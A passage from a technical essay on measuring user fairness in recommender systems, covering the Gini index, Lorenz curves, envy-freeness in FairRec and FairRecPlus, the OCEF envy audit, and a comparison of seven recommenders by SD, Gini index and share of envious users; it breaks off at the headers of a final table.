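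Gastwirth also shows that when one person in a large population gains and nobody loses, the Gini index falls if that person is below the percentile 50 + 50G and rises if they are above it. With the basic method's Gini index of 0.549 on the songs, the threshold is at about the 77th percentile. A better list for a user at the 70th percentile would therefore lower the index, even though that user is already better served than most. The SD rises whenever an above-average user gains, so it penalizes more improvements of this kind. Levelling down still lowers the Gini index when the users who lose are near the top.

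The worst-served user also sets a ceiling on the index. The click-rate study proves a bound that simplifies to

G ≤ (1 − 1/m) × (1 − lowest score ÷ μ)

If the worst-served user gets at least half the mean score, the Gini index is below 0.5. For the four users in the table, the bound is 0.15, which equals their Gini index because everyone except the best-served user has the lowest score. If any user scores zero, the bound is 1 − 1/m, which any set of scores satisfies, so it is of little help for offline lists, where zeros are common.

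A Lorenz curve contains more information than any of these numbers. It plots the share of the total that goes to the worst-served 10% of users, 20% and so on, and the Gini index measures how far the curve falls below the line of equality. In the click-rate study's simulation, an equal split would have given the two worst-served of five users 40% of the total utility. They got 14% when the system learned from logged clicks and 36% when it assigned items at random.

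If one system's curve lies above another's throughout, every measure that satisfies the transfer principle and is independent of scale and population size ranks the first system as more equal. If the curves cross, these measures can rank the systems differently. Schwartz and Winship compared the income distributions of twelve countries and found crossings in 50 of the 66 pairs. The Gini index and the coefficient of variation, which is the SD divided by the mean, ranked ten of the 66 pairs differently.

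### Which users lose

Neither a Lorenz curve nor a Gini index identifies which users have the lowest scores. Leonhardt and colleagues worry about an online shop that recommends proven products to rich customers and untested ones to poor customers. The Gini index would be the same if the rich customers got the untested products instead, provided the overall set of scores didn't change.

Fu, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-Aware Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graphs*, therefore measured fairness to groups as well as to individuals. A knowledge graph is a network of facts about users, products and brands. A recommender can follow a path through it, for example from a customer's key chain to another buyer of the same key chain, then to a bracelet that buyer bought. The path also serves as an explanation for the recommendation. Customers who buy little have a narrower range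 of paths, and their recommendations tend to be worse.

Fu and colleagues re-ranked the candidates of existing recommenders to correct for this. Their algorithm gives more weight to varied and less common types of path, then looks for the ten items per user with the highest total predicted preference, subject to a limit on unfairness taken from the original system. The limit can apply to the gap in mean recommendation quality between the most active 5% of customers and the rest, or to the Gini index of individual customers' NDCG or F1. On Amazon's beauty products and mobile phones, the re-ranked lists had a lower Gini index than the originals at every tested weighting of the two path criteria.

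For clothing, with a path-finding recommender called PGPR, the inactive customers' mean NDCG rose from 2.79% to 3.09%, while the active customers' fell from 4.20% to 3.32%. This narrowed the gap between the groups from 1.41 to 0.23 percentage points. The overall mean rose from 2.86% to 3.10% because 95% of the customers are inactive.

Despite this near-equality between the groups, the Gini index for individuals must have remained high. The lowest possible non-zero NDCG at 10 is about 0.064, which a customer gets when at least ten items are relevant but only one is recommended, in tenth place. Since the mean was 3.10% (0.031), at most 49% of customers can have had a relevant item in their top ten. The rest scored zero, so the Gini index was at least 0.51. It was probably much higher, because most clothing customers had bought only a few items, and a single relevant recommendation would have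 given them an NDCG well above 0.064.

For CDs and vinyl, the same method narrowed the gap while raising the mean for both groups, from 6.53% to 7.68% for inactive customers and from 14.94% to 15.07% for active ones. Individual customers within each group may still have been worse off.

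## Envy between customers when a platform guarantees exposure to sellers

Patro and colleagues' algorithm, FairRec, guarantees every seller on a platform a particular number of places in customers' lists, unlike the algorithms Leonhardt and colleagues studied, which bring neglected films into users' lists without such a guarantee. The guarantee makes customers' lists worse, and Patro and colleagues wanted to spread that loss fairly. They measured the result by the SD of customers' utility and by envy.

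### From dividing goods to recommending them

In 1967 the economist Duncan Foley proposed testing whether a division is fair by asking whether anyone prefers another person's share to their own. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, notes that the economist Jan Tinbergen had discussed the same test in 1953, but credits Foley with making it known. In this sense, a person envies another's share if they would choose it over their own, whatever they feel about its owner.

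An equal split of divisible goods is always envy-free. If two people have to divide a single indivisible item, no division is envy-free, because whoever gets nothing envies the other. Recommenders normally avoid this problem because they can show the same product to everyone. Guaranteeing exposure to sellers makes good places scarce again, because each list holds only k products and some of them must now be products that few customers want.

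Patro and colleagues used data from Google Local, a service for finding nearby businesses, on 11,172 customers and 855 businesses in New York City. Recommending 20 businesses to each customer fills 223,440 places, so the platform can guarantee each business at most 261 of them. Ordinary top-20 lists give many businesses far fewer. When relevance was a business's average rating divided by its distance from the customer, the less exposed half of the businesses got 32% of the places. When a matrix factorisation model predicted relevance from ratings, the less exposed half got 5%. On data from the music site Last.fm, with 1,892 listeners and 17,632 artists, the less exposed half of the artists got 11%.

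If a business appears in only 50 top-20 lists, a guarantee of 261 places means adding it to 211 more. In each of these, it displaces a business that the system predicts the customer would like better. The crudest way to meet the guarantee is to recommend to each customer the k products with the least exposure so far. Exposure then becomes almost equal, but customers lose a lot of utility, and some lose much more than others.

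### Taking turns

With m customers and n products, FairRec works as follows:

1. Make the same number of copies of every product, namely α × m × k ÷ n, rounded down. The platform chooses α, the share of the highest possible guarantee that it wants to give.
2. Put the customers in an arbitrary order. Each in turn receives the product with the highest predicted relevance to them, among those that still have copies left and are not yet in their list.
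3. Repeat these rounds until the copies run out or the next customer has nothing left to choose.
4. Fill any remaining places with each customer's best remaining products, now with unlimited copies.

On the Google data with α = 1, the copies cover all but 285 of the 223,440 places. With α = 0.5, they cover about half. Every business gets at least one place, and at least n − k of them, here 835 of 855, get the full guarantee. The rest can get less if the only copies left are of businesses that the next customer already has.

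For customers, Patro and colleagues aim for envy-freeness up to one item, a weaker condition than Foley's that economists use for indivisible goods. Customer u may prefer v's list, but the preference must disappear once the item that u values most is removed from v's list:

V(u, Lᵤ) ≥ V(u, Lᵥ) − V(u, best item in Lᵥ)

V is the total predicted relevance to u of the items in question.

The proof relies on the order of the turns. Suppose Ana always picks just before Ben. She chooses first in every round, so she likes her pick at least as much as his, and over all rounds she does not envy him. Ben may envy Ana, but he makes his first pick before her second, his second before her third, and so on. He therefore likes each of his picks at least as much as her next one, and if her first pick were removed, he would not prefer her list to his own.

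*Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) states this result as a theorem for cases where a bundle is worth the sum of its items, and shows that taking turns can fail in other cases, even with two people. FairRec is one of those other cases, because a second copy of a product adds nothing to a list and step 2 rules it out. The proof assumes that Ana could have taken whatever Ben takes after her, which is false if she already has that product.

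A small example shows that the guarantee can fail. Ana, Ben and Cleo take turns in that order until each has four albums. There are two jazz, two rock and two folk albums, with two copies of each. Ana's predicted relevance is 10 for a jazz album, 9 for a rock album and 1 for a folk album. Ben prefers rock, then jazz, then folk, and Cleo prefers rock, then folk, then jazz. In the first two rounds, Ana takes both jazz albums while Ben and Cleo take every copy of the rock albums. One copy of each jazz album remains, but Ana already has both, so she has to take the two folk albums, and Ben takes the jazz. Her list is worth 22 to her and Ben's is worth 38. Even without one of its jazz albums, Ben's list would be worth 28 to her. Ana therefore envies Ben by more than one item, although she picked first in every round.

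Where envy-freeness up to one item does hold, its strength depends on how much of a list's value a single item can account for. If a customer's top 20 products are equally relevant, each accounts for 5% of the value of the best possible list. If relevance is rating divided by distance, one item can account for far more. A four-star restaurant a tenth of a mile away scores 40, and a four-star restaurant a mile away scores 4. If the customer's best list contains one restaurant at the shorter distance and 19 at the longer, the nearby restaurant accounts for 34% of the list's value, yet a list that lacks it can still be envy-free up to one item.

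### What the experiments found

Patro and colleagues measure a customer's utility as the share of the top-k list's predicted relevance that the customer keeps, which is how Leonhardt and colleagues measured satisfaction. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (Biswas, Patro and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiments with more competing methods and a modified algorithm, FairRecPlus. The numbers below are for the Google data with rating divided by distance, 20 recommendations and α = 0.5. The papers show mean envy only as curves, so the other entries describe the general pattern across datasets.

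| Method | Mean utility | SD of utility | Mean envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top k | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FairRec | 0.9834 | 0.0167 | near 0 |
| FairRecPlus | 0.9841 | 0.0169 | below FairRec's |
| Half top products, half random or least exposed | moderate | fairly low | near 0 |
| Bonus for low exposure, or approximate exposure constraints | lower than FairRec's | higher than FairRec's | near 0 |
| All random, or all least exposed | very low | high | highest |

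FairRec kept over 98% of the predicted relevance while guaranteeing sellers half of the highest possible minimum exposure. However, its mean envy was close to that of methods that served customers considerably worse. If the system fills half of every list with random products, all customers lose utility, but none would gain much from another customer's list, because it is also half random and the other half was chosen for someone else. Similarly, raising α slightly lowered mean utility and slightly raised the SD, but barely changed mean envy.

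FairRecPlus reduces envy by exchanging lists between customers. If every customer envies another, a chain from each customer to one they envy must eventually return to someone already on it, forming a loop. Each customer in the loop can then take the list of the customer they envy, which they prefer to their own. Sellers keep the same exposure because the system shows the same lists to different customers. FairRecPlus looks for such loops after each round of turns.

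FairRecPlus lowered mean envy and raised mean utility compared with FairRec, but it also raised the SD from 0.0167 to 0.0169. It is therefore fairer than FairRec when measured by envy, but very slightly less fair when measured by SD. Removing the loops is also slow. In the worst case, the work grows with the fourth power of the number of customers, whereas FairRec's grows only in proportion to that number.

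Sellers in these studies care only about how often they appear, whereas people on both sides of a dating site care whom they meet. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an extension by Freeman and colleagues that requires matches to be envy-free up to one match on both sides at once. They proved that such a matching always exists if all members of each side rank the other side identically, which is rarely true of people looking for a partner.

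### Predictions as their own yardstick

An unmodified top-k list scores 1 for every customer, however wrong the predictions are, as it does with Leonhardt and colleagues' satisfaction score. The SD is then 0, and so is envy, because no other list can score above 1. The zeros in the first row of the table are therefore not evidence that top-k lists treat customers fairly.

Rampisela points out this flaw and concludes that the utility score is pointless for such lists. Her correction replaces predicted relevance with relevance recorded in the hidden test data:

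utility of list L for user u = (sum of recorded relevance to u over the items in L) ÷ (sum of recorded relevance over the k items most relevant to u)

For Ana and Ben in the first example, this is the same as precision at 10. If their lists were the system's top-10 lists, the original formula would give each of them a utility of 1 and no envy, while the corrected formula gives each a utility of 0.2 and the envy of 0.6 found earlier.

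FairRec's mean utility of 0.9834 still means that the lists kept 98.34% of the relevance the system had predicted. This is useful for a platform that trusts its predictions and wants to know how much relevance customers would lose if it guaranteed exposure to sellers. But the original formula can never show that a guarantee makes customers better off, even if some of them would prefer the products it adds to their lists.

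The Google data contain 25,686 reviews, or 2.3 per customer, which is too few for the correction. If a researcher hid a fifth of the reviews for testing, more than half of the customers would have no hidden review, and their corrected utility would be undefined because its denominator would be zero. The Last.fm data contain about 49 artists per listener, so hiding a fifth would provide roughly ten per listener for testing.

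### An average over 999,000 pairs

Even with the corrected utility, mean envy can be close to zero when every user has good reason to complain, because it averages over all m(m − 1) ordered pairs of users. Suppose 1,000 users form 500 couples like Ana and Ben. Each user scores 0.2, would score 0.8 with their partner's list, and would find nothing relevant in anyone else's. Each envies only one of the 999 other users, so mean envy is 0.6 ÷ 999, or about 0.0006. The SD and the Gini index are both 0 because all users have the same score, so the platform appears almost perfectly fair by all three measures.

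| 1,000 users | Mean envy | What an envious user could gain |
|---|---|---|
| One user envies one other by 0.6 | 0.0000006 | 0.6 |
| Every user envies one other by 0.6 | 0.0006 | 0.6 |
| Every user envies 500 others by 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Mean envy is 83 times as high in the last row as in the second, although each user has only a sixth as much to gain. Mean envy increases with the number of other lists that would be better for a user, but a user can use only one list at a time. It makes little difference to someone with a poor list whether one other person or five hundred received a better one, because the system could copy any of those lists.

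The problem gets worse as the population becomes more varied. If 1,000 people with unrelated tastes joined the 500 couples, mean envy among the original users would fall by about half, although their lists would not change. If the newcomers instead had the same tastes and lists as the original users, each user would envy two others, and mean envy would stay almost constant.

Published scores are therefore hard to interpret on their own, and the formulas also differ. Patro and colleagues' formula for mean envy divides by the number of sellers, though they evidently mean the number of customers. Rampisela's formula doubles the average. Even with this doubling, the 500 couples would score only 0.0012, whereas most of the recommenders that Rampisela and colleagues tested scored between about 0.04 and 0.14.

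Averaging also loses one advantage of Foley's test, which doesn't require comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Whether Ana prefers Ben's list to her own depends only on her preferences, but adding her envy of 0.6 to somebody else's envy of 0.1 assumes that both numbers are amounts of the same thing.

Mean envy is also slow to calculate, because a program has to score every user's list for every other user. For the 2,178 test users of one MovieLens dataset, Rampisela and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per recommender, compared with less than a hundredth of a second for the SD. At the same speed, a million users would take more than 13 years. A random sample of pairs could be used to estimate the mean, but with the 500 couples above, a sample of 1,000 pairs would contain on average only one with any envy. Mean maximum envy and the share of envious users, which are based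 on each user's largest envy, would be 0.6 and 100% on that platform.

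## Auditing envy by trying other users' recommendations

Do and colleagues measure the envy a recommender causes by mean maximum envy and the share of envious users. Their main proposal is to detect envy on a live platform by showing users one another's recommendations and recording how they react. Patro and colleagues had relied on predicted relevance instead.

### Equal scores and best lists

Audits of fairness to users usually test either whether people receive the same recommendations or whether they are equally satisfied. An audit of the first kind might check whether women and men see the same job advertisements, but a difference may reflect different preferences as well as discrimination. Do and colleagues reject equal satisfaction as a goal because it can require worse recommendations for some users.

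Aiming for equal satisfaction can also create envy. Suppose a system recommends each user either a jazz album, which Ana rates 1.0 and Ben 0.5, or a rock album, which Ana rates 0.5 and Ben 0.2. If both get the jazz album, neither envies the other. To equalise their scores at 0.5, the system has to give Ana the rock album instead. Ben's score stays the same, but Ana now envies him by 0.5, the difference between her ratings of the two albums.

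Giving everyone their best list leaves no envy, and the proof takes one line. Let L*ᵤ be the list that scores highest for user u among all the lists the system could show. No list scores higher for u, and that includes L*ᵥ, the best list for v:

S(u, L*ᵤ) = max over all L of S(u, L) ≥ S(u, L*ᵥ)

User u therefore does not envy v, and the same holds for every pair.

The proof assumes that u could also have received L*ᵥ. This is true as long as one user's list does not restrict another's. If there were only one copy of the jazz album, the system could not give both Ana and Ben their best list. FairRec's guarantee to sellers has a similar effect.

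An exposure rule does not cause envy if it applies to every list separately and in the same way. For example, a platform might require each category's share of a user's recommendations to match its share of the catalogue. Any list allowed for user v is then also allowed for user u, so if each user receives the allowed list they like best, no user envies another.

Envy can return if the rule depends on the user. In an example from Do and colleagues, each category's share of a user's recommendations must match its share of the total relevance to that user. One user values the two items in the first category at 1 and 0, and the two in the second at 0.8 and 0.7. The first category accounts for 1 of the 2.5 total, so it gets 40% of the recommendations. The system does best by recommending the first item 40% of the time and the third 60%, for an average value of 0.88. A second user, whose values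 for the two categories are swapped, gets the same two items in the opposite proportions. Those recommendations would give the first user 0.92, so each user envies the other by 0.04.

### How the tolerance changes the verdict

Both of the measures that Do and colleagues use start from each user's largest envy:

mean maximum envy = (1/m) Σᵤ maxᵥ envy(u, v)

share of envious users = (number of users with maxᵥ envy(u, v) > ε) ÷ m

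They calculated both for simulated preferences of about 1,900 Last.fm listeners and 2,000 MovieLens users. One set of recommendations gave everyone their best item, and the other came from an optimisation that penalised unequal scores.

| | Last.fm: best | Last.fm: equalised | MovieLens: best | MovieLens: equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 1,726 | 1,552 | 1,761 | 1,671 |
| Mean maximum envy | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 |
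| Share of envious users, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 61% | 0% | 13% |

Equalising cost users 10% of their total utility on Last.fm and 5% on MovieLens, and it created envy on both.

The MovieLens figures of 0.04 and 13% are consistent with very different situations. Perhaps 13% of users envied someone by 0.31 and the rest envied nobody. Or perhaps 13% envied someone by 0.06 and the rest envied someone by 0.037, just below the tolerance.

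| Largest envy per user | Mean maximum envy | Share at ε = 0.03 | Share at ε = 0.05 | Share at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% at 0.31, the rest at 0 | 0.04 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 13% at 0.06, the rest at 0.037 | 0.04 | 100% | 13% | 0% |

At ε = 0.05 the two systems look equally fair, but the first looks much fairer at 0.03 and the second looks much fairer at 0.10. A single share is therefore of little use unless the tolerance corresponds to a difference that users would care about.

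Rampisela and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 0.05. Because precision at 10 changes in steps of 0.1, this counts everyone who would gain even one relevant item, and any other tolerance below 0.1 would produce the same share.

This also indicates that they probably swapped mean envy and mean maximum envy in their results. If every envious user has a largest envy of at least 0.1, mean maximum envy must be at least a tenth of the share of envious users. For one nearest-neighbour recommender on Last.fm, they report that 65% of users are envious, so mean maximum envy should be at least 0.065. They report 0.0025, whereas the 0.0897 they report as mean envy would fit. The same is true of all seven recommenders on their video dataset and on the larger of their two film datasets. If the measures were swapped, the typical scores of 0.04 to 0.14 that they label mean envy are really mean maximum envy,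 and actual mean envy was at most about 0.005.

### Reactions that nobody recorded

Do and colleagues could calculate envy exactly because they had simulated users' preferences. A real platform's logs contain only users' reactions to items they came across.

In the first example with Ana and Ben, Ana would have liked eight of the ten items in Ben's list. If she never saw them, the logs contain no reaction from her, and an offline evaluation counts all eight as irrelevant. Her score with Ben's list is then 0 instead of 0.8, and her envy is 0 instead of 0.6. Offline evaluation can therefore miss a system's unfairness when the system never shows users the items they would love.

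*A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) likewise warns that envy based on true preferences is hard to measure offline, because it depends on how users would have reacted to other recommendations. A model can predict these reactions, but it may be wrong about the same users whom the recommender serves badly. Do and colleagues therefore think that algorithms such as FairRec cannot guarantee fairness to users without separate evidence that the predicted preferences are accurate.

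### The audit as a bandit problem

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem named after slot machines, which are nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it.

In the audit, each arm is one user's recommendation policy, the rule the system uses to choose what to show that user in a given situation. Arm 0 is the audited user's own policy, and arms 1 to K are the policies of K other users. Suppose the audited user has just played a song. To pull arm 3, the auditor queries the system for what it would play next for user 3, plays that to the audited user and records the reaction as a number from 0 to 1. AIhub's *Interview with Virginie Do* (2022) lists likes, shares and ratings as examples of reactions that can be used. The value of an arm, μₖ, is the audited user's long-run average reaction to that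 policy.

The gambler wants to win money, whereas the auditor only wants to know whether any μₖ is greater than μ₀. For each arm, the audit calculates a lower and an upper bound around the average reaction so far. The bounds move closer together as reactions accumulate, and they are wide enough to contain the true values throughout the audit with a chosen probability. The algorithm, called OCEF (Online Certification of Envy-Freeness), then works as follows:

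1. Treat all K other users' policies as candidates.
2. Pick a candidate, for example at random.
3. Show the audited user a recommendation from it, unless the audit knows the value of the user's own policy less precisely than that of some candidate, or the user's average might fall too low. In either case, show the user's own recommendation instead.
4. Record the reaction and update the bounds.
5. Drop every candidate whose upper bound is no higher than the lower bound of the user's own policy plus ε.
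6. Report envy if a candidate's lower bound is above the upper bound of the user's own policy. Report no envy beyond ε if no candidates remain. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the user's own policy has bounds of 0.50 and 0.54. A candidate with bounds of 0.56 and 0.62 proves envy. The audit drops a candidate with bounds of 0.45 and 0.53, because even 0.53 is below 0.50 + 0.05. It keeps testing a candidate with bounds of 0.48 and 0.57 until further reactions narrow those bounds.

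A verdict of envy means that at least one candidate policy is better for the user than their own, while a verdict of no envy means only that none is better by more than ε. If a user would gain 0.03 from someone else's recommendations and ε is at least 0.03, either verdict is correct. Without this margin, the audit might never end when another policy suits the user exactly as well as their own.

Trying other people's recommendations can annoy the audited user, so step 3 enforces a limit. At every point in the audit, it must hold that

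average value of the policies used so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀

If the user's own recommendations are worth 0.6 and α is 0.05, the average may not fall below 0.57. If all other policies are worth 0.3 to this user, at most one recommendation in ten can come from them. Because these values are unknown, the audit uses cautious estimates, low for other users' recommendations and high for the user's own. The limit applies only to the average, so the user may still get individual recommendations they dislike.

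An outside researcher could not run this audit, because it requires access to the platform's recommendation policies. Showing someone another person's recommendations might also reveal that person's tastes. Do and colleagues assume that the auditor has dealt with these privacy problems and with the ethics of experimenting on users.

### Guarantees and sample sizes

Do and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, OCEF gives a correct verdict and never breaks the limit. They also bound how long it takes. Apart from logarithms, and if α is generous, the number of recommendations grows with the sum of 1/ηₖ² over the candidates, where

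ηₖ = max(μₖ − μ₀, μ₀ + ε − μₖ)

This quantity is large when a candidate is clearly better or clearly worse than the user's own policy, and smallest, at ε/2, when the candidate is better by exactly half the tolerance. Halving ε can therefore make the audit four times as long. If α is very strict, the audit's length is also inversely proportional to α.

Comparing every user with every other user would be impractical on a large platform, so Do and colleagues weaken the criterion and audit a random sample. With δ = ε = 0.05, their certificate means that for at least 90% of users, at most 10% of other users have recommendations that would give them a gain of more than 0.05. This requires auditing 41 users, each against the policies of 75 other users.

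These numbers follow from simple probabilities and don't depend on the size of the platform. If more than 10% of users were envious in this sense, the chance of drawing 41 users with no envious ones among them would be below 0.9⁴¹, or 1.3%. If a user envied more than 10% of the others, the chance that 75 draws would include none of those others would be below 0.9⁷⁵, or 0.04%.

The drawback is that the audit can miss widespread envy if each person envies only a few others. Suppose a million users form couples like Ana and Ben, and everyone would gain 0.6 from their partner's list. The chance that any of the 41 audited users has their partner among the 75 is 0.3%. The platform would almost certainly get its certificate, and the certificate would be correct, even though every user is envious.

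The audit also needs a great many reactions from each user. By Do and colleagues' formula for the bounds, with the width setting from their simpler simulations, 10,000 reactions to one of the 75 policies determine its value only to within 0.07. If all 75 suit the user exactly as well as their own, dropping them takes roughly 80,000 reactions to each, or six million recommendations in total. If all 75 are worse by 0.3, dropping them takes about 1,600 reactions to each, or around 120,000 recommendations. At 1,000 a day, that would take four months, even without the limit on worse recommendations.

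Over such a period, people's tastes change and the recommender learns, but the guarantees assume that both stay fixed. Do and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable if significant changes take weeks. In the interview with AIhub, Do says that the method needs a better model of how user behaviour changes during the audit. In an appendix to the paper, Do and colleagues suggest comparing groups instead of individuals, which would need less exploration. This works only if a group's members have similar preferences and get similar recommendations, because otherwise the group's average policy is not the policy of anyone in it.

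### What the audit costs users

All of the experiments used simulated users. For the Last.fm and MovieLens tests, Do and colleagues filled in the missing preferences with a model and treated the completed set as the users' true preferences. They trained a recommender on 70% of these preferences. They drew each simulated reaction at random, using the user's preference for the item as the probability that the reaction was positive.

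The audit was tested on two datasets, using one system with envy and one without for each. In the systems without envy, the audit made recommendations worse on average, and more so when α was higher. In the systems with envy, envious audited users got better recommendations during the audit than before, because the audit tried policies that suited them better.

A stricter limit sometimes made the audit shorter because the auditor had to show more of the user's own recommendations. Showing more of them narrows the bounds on μ₀, which every comparison depends on. If the limit is very strict, the audit takes longer because the auditor can rarely try other users' recommendations.

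When the system turns out to be envy-free, the audited users have received worse recommendations for everyone else's benefit. Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki (2025), in *Envious Explore and Exploit*, study this kind of burden among users with identical preferences. In their example, two options each have a random quality between 0 and 1 that changes every round. The first user tries option A. The second gets A too if its quality was at least 0.5, and B otherwise. The expected quality is 0.5 for the first user and 0.625 for the second, so users who often go first get worse recommendations overall. They show that a system can limit this difference if it can influence who goes first. Do and colleagues' audit can't spread the burden across users as easily, because it needs thousands of reactions from the same person.

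### A user whose tastes nobody shares

*Envy-Free but Still Unfair* (Aird, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform with 99 users who like only blue items and one who likes only red items. If everyone gets the same five blue items, the red user gets nothing they like but envies nobody, because no other list contains a red item either. OCEF would try the other users' policies, find none that is better and report no envy, although the system could have shown this user five red items.

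The Gini index of this system is only 0.01, because 99 of the 100 users have the same score. But it still reflects how the red user is treated. If everyone's list contained four blue items and one red one, the index would fall to 0.0075, while envy would stay at zero.

Aird and colleagues also give the reverse case, in which everyone gets two items they like and three they don't, but would get three they like from the list of a user of the other colour. Scores are equal and everyone is envious. They count this as perfectly fair and conclude that envy is generally unsuitable for measuring fairness in recommendation. This is a weaker objection to envy-based measures than the red user who gets nothing, because the system could raise everyone's score from 0.4 to 0.6 by using lists it already produces.

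Do and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own experiments when they varied the number of latent factors, the length of the vectors in a matrix factorisation model. With a single factor, the model recommended the same popular items to everyone, so there was no envy. Envy appeared with a moderate number of factors and declined again once the model had enough to capture people's preferences. A system can therefore be free of envy because it serves everyone well or because it recommends the same items to everyone.

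The envy-free systems in the audit experiments were closer to the second kind. They recommended one item at a time, chosen at random but with better odds for items with higher predicted scores. A setting called the inverse temperature controls how strongly the scores affect the odds. At the value of 5 used for the envy-free systems, if one of 2,500 items has a predicted score of 1 and the rest have 0, the system picks that item 6% of the time. At 10, the value that the main text gives for the systems with envy, it picks that item 90% of the time. Do and colleagues attribute the lack of envy at the lower setting to users getting more similar, nearly random recommendations.

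They do not discuss the isolated user directly, but they describe envy-freeness as a complement to other audits, and an appendix explains when it would guarantee good recommendations. A policy is potentially best if it would be the best one for some conceivable user. The guarantee requires that, for each potentially best policy, some actual user has a policy whose value to anybody differs by at most ε̃. If nobody has envy beyond ε either, then everyone's recommendations are within ε + ε̃ of the best possible. The guarantee does not cover the red user because nobody on the platform has a policy that resembles showing five red items.

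Do and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is demanding, because there are usually far more potentially best policies than users. With 2,500 items and only two situations in which to recommend them, there are 6.25 million such policies. They give this as a reason to audit envy, which involves trying only the policies that the system already uses. But to discover that the red user could be served better, an auditor would have to try items that the system currently recommends to nobody.

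## Seven recommenders ranked by every measure

The studies discussed so far used different data and usually only one or two of the measures, so we cannot tell from them whether the same recommender would be fairest by every measure. Rampisela and colleagues tested this by calculating all the measures for the same recommendation lists. The recommenders' rankings by SD and by Gini index were nearly opposite.

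### The test

The comparison used four datasets. Last.fm records which artists people listened to, and QK-video records which videos they shared. ML-10M and ML-20M contain film ratings from MovieLens, and a rating of at least 3 out of 5 counted as relevant. Rampisela and colleagues used 60% of the interactions for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. They split the film data by date, training on earlier ratings and testing on later ones, and split the other two datasets at random. Each dataset had between 1,523 and 3,514 test users.

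The seven recommenders learn only from records of who interacted with what:

- User-based nearest neighbours recommends what similar users liked.
- Item-based nearest neighbours recommends items similar to those in the user's history.
- BPR learns to rank the items a user has interacted with above all others.
- NMF, here short for neural matrix factorisation, combines user and item vectors with a neural network.
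- MVAE compresses a user's history into a short vector and predicts further items from it.
- NGCF and NCL treat interactions as links in a network of users and items.

Each recommender ran with the settings that gave the highest NDCG at 10 on the validation data. Every user got ten recommendations.

### Comparing rankings with Kendall's τ

Each measure puts the seven recommenders in order from best to worst. Kendall's τ compares two such orders pair by pair. If there are no ties, it is

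τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Seven recommenders form 21 pairs. If two measures order 20 of those pairs the same way and reverse one, τ is 19/21, or 0.90. Rampisela and colleagues treat two rankings as equivalent when τ is at least 0.9, so equivalent rankings of seven recommenders can differ in at most one pair.

They compared every fairness measure with six effectiveness measures, including NDCG, precision and hit rate. For the SD, τ ranged from −1 to −0.52, and for the Gini index from 0.43 to 1. Even at −0.52, the SD puts 16 of the 21 pairs in the opposite order. The correlations with mean NDCG are typical:

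| τ with mean NDCG | Last.fm | QK-video | ML-10M | ML-20M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD of NDCG | −0.71 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −1 |
| Gini index of NDCG | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Share of envious users | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

A positive number means that the more effective recommenders tend to count as fairer. On all four datasets, the recommender with the lowest mean NDCG was the fairest by SD, and the one with the highest mean NDCG was the fairest by the Gini index.

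| Dataset | Lowest NDCG and lowest SD | Highest NDCG and lowest Gini index | Fewest envious users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm | User-based neighbours | NCL | Item-based neighbours |
| QK-video | Item-based neighbours | NCL | MVAE |
| ML-10M | MVAE | User-based neighbours | MVAE |
| ML-20M | MVAE | User-based neighbours | User-based neighbours |

The conflict arises because the Gini index divides by the mean. On Last.fm, NCL's SD was only 4% higher than that of user-based neighbours (0.2124 against 0.2040), but its mean NDCG was 20% higher, so its scores were less spread out relative to their mean. On all four datasets, the recommender with the lowest SD relative to its mean also had the lowest Gini index.

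Some of these rankings depend on tiny differences. On ML-20M, the Gini index was 0.7021 for user-based neighbours and 0.7022 for NGCF, and Kendall's τ gives this pair the same weight as any other. Rampisela and colleagues leave the statistical power of the measures to future work, so it is unclear which of the close results would hold for another sample of users. The rankings also depend on the effectiveness score. Calculating the SD from precision instead of NDCG makes item-based neighbours, rather than MVAE, the fairest recommender on ML-20M. The same change to the Gini index puts NCL ahead of user-based neighbours on ML-10M.

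### The weakest recommender on the video data

The conflict between SD and the Gini index is clearest on QK-video, where most lists contained nothing relevant.

| Recommender | Mean NDCG | SD of NDCG | Gini index of NDCG | Share of envious users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCL | 0.0381 | 0.1188 | 0.9120 | 56% |
| NGCF | 0.0375 | 0.1191 | 0.9156 | 81% |
| User-based neighbours | 0.0331 | 0.1089 | 0.9215 | 77% |
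| MVAE | 0.0314 | 0.1079 | 0.9265 | 39% |
| BPR | 0.0290 | 0.1058 | 0.9344 | 84% |
| NMF | 0.0231 | 0.0910 | 0.9425 | 68% |
| Item-based neighbours | 0.0091 | 0.0539 | 0.9733 | 91% |

The item-based neighbours recommender recommended no relevant videos to 96% of users. It was still by far the fairest of the seven by standard deviation, but the least fair by the Gini index.

The low SD of item-based neighbours was almost inevitable, because with a mean of 0.0091 the SD cannot exceed √(0.0091 × 0.9909), or 0.095. Five of the other six recommenders had a higher SD than that, so item-based neighbours would have ranked as fairer than those five however unevenly its few successes were spread across users.

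The Gini index was high because so many users scored zero, which is easiest to see with precision. Item-based neighbours had a hit rate of 0.0396, so the share of users without a hit was 0.9604, and the Gini index of precision was 0.9618. For the other six recommenders, the Gini index of precision also exceeded the share of users without a hit by less than 0.01.

The two numbers are so close because users with a hit rarely had more than one. Dividing the mean precision of item-based neighbours, 0.0041, by its hit rate gives 0.104, or 1.04 relevant videos per successful list. If every successful list contained exactly one relevant video, a share h of users would have a precision of 0.1 and the rest would have 0. The two measures would then depend on nothing but the hit rate:

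SD = 0.1 × √(h(1 − h))

Gini index = 1 − h

These formulas come close to the reported scores.

| Recommender | Hit rate | SD from formula | Reported SD | Gini index from formula | Reported Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
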